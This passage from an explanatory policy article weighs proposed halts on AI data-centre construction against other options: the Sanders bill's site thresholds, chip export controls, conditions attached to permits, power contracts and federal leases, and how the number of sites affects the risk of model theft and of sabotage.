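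The Sanders bill is meant to be more selective. It covers sites that develop or run AI "at scale", and sites above 20 MW with either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kW. A hospital's own server room would normally not be covered. But the halt would apply to a new 30 MW colocation building with liquid cooling where the hospital planned to rent space, even if no tenant used AI. The bill does not define "at scale" or distinguish between training and inference.

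Raising the threshold to several hundred megawatts would exempt most ordinary buildings, but it would encourage developers to split their training across smaller sites. Any threshold based on one site's power involves this trade-off. Developers could also still train new models in existing buildings during a halt, perhaps by moving other work out.

### Moving abroad

AI training is the easiest data centre work to move, so a national halt could send it overseas. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of computing costs about $38 billion, including $26 billion for servers and networks. A developer can install that equipment in another country, and before construction starts the developer will have invested little in the American site.

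The Sanders bill would close much of this gap by banning exports of American computing hardware to AI data centres in any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have laws that match the bill's demands, so the ban would cut off allies as well as rivals. It would do less to stop China, which makes some of its own AI chips. For now, China's sites are far smaller than American ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. But the longer an American halt lasted, the more time Chinese companies would have to catch up.

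The bill therefore needed controls on chips for its controls on land to work. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* also suggests that chips are a more effective point of control than sites. It finds that spreading training over several sites would greatly ease Europe's shortage of electricity but would not provide any more chips.

### Conditions instead of a halt

Governments could instead allow construction but attach conditions. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), called a national moratorium "a blunt and economically costly response" and preferred that developers pay the extra costs they cause. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants to combine the two approaches through a statewide halt, with exceptions for projects that do not raise bills, pollute or rely on secret deals.

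These conditions protect customers and neighbours. Conditions on AI itself could include security standards, inspections, tests of new models or a power meter that can detect training. How feasible each one is depends on who sets it.

| Condition attached to | Who sets it | What it could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning permit | County board | Limits on noise, height and cooling | Virginia's counties almost certainly have no power to regulate AI models |
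| Power contract | Utility and state regulator | Detailed metering, power cuts in emergencies | A site with its own turbines may not need the contract |
| Lease of federal land | Federal agency | Security standards, inspections, model tests | Developers can build on private land |

Federal land is the best place to govern AI through control over sites, because the government acts as a landlord and a developer that dislikes the terms can go elsewhere. Joe Biden's order of January 2025 told agencies to include security requirements in leases and to have developers assess the national security implications of models they trained on the sites. Trump revoked the order in July 2025. A dozen Democrats in Congress now want to limit or ban data centres on public land, according to Political Wire's *Democrats Want to Ban Data Centers On Federal Lands* (2026). A complete ban would prevent the government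 from using leases to set such terms.

Voluntary conditions work only if the government offers something developers want. Faster access to power is probably the most valuable offer, because projects wait years for it. But giving some projects faster access does not add to the electricity supply, so other customers might have to wait longer. Conditions on leases would also not apply to developers that already had enough sites, while a national law on AI developers would apply wherever they trained their models.

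### Are concentrated sites easier to guard or to attack?

Sastry and colleagues warn that hackers or insiders could steal a trained model, and the number of sites affects this risk. Suppose every site that holds a copy has a 1 per cent chance of a successful theft each year, independent of the others. With one site the yearly risk is 1 per cent, but with 23 it is

1 − 0.99²³ = 21 per cent.

A single campus also needs only one set of guards and inspectors, so its owner can afford better ones. This advantage shrinks once a company releases its model, because the company usually copies the model to many data centres to serve users.

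The comparison is reversed for sabotage and accidents. An attack or fire that closes the only campus stops all the work, while losing one of 23 equal sites removes about 4 per cent of the capacity. Attackers can also find large sites easily, because they can buy the same satellite images as Epoch AI. Separate buildings give less protection when they share power lines, as Northern Virginia's data centres do. In July 2024 and again in July 2026, a failure on a single line there led many data centres to disconnect from the grid at once.

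A government worried mainly about theft should therefore prefer a few well-guarded training sites, while one worried about losing banking or emergency services should want the computers that run them spread across several regions. Site rules could serve both aims if they treated training and essential cloud services separately, but regulators would again need to know what each building is for.
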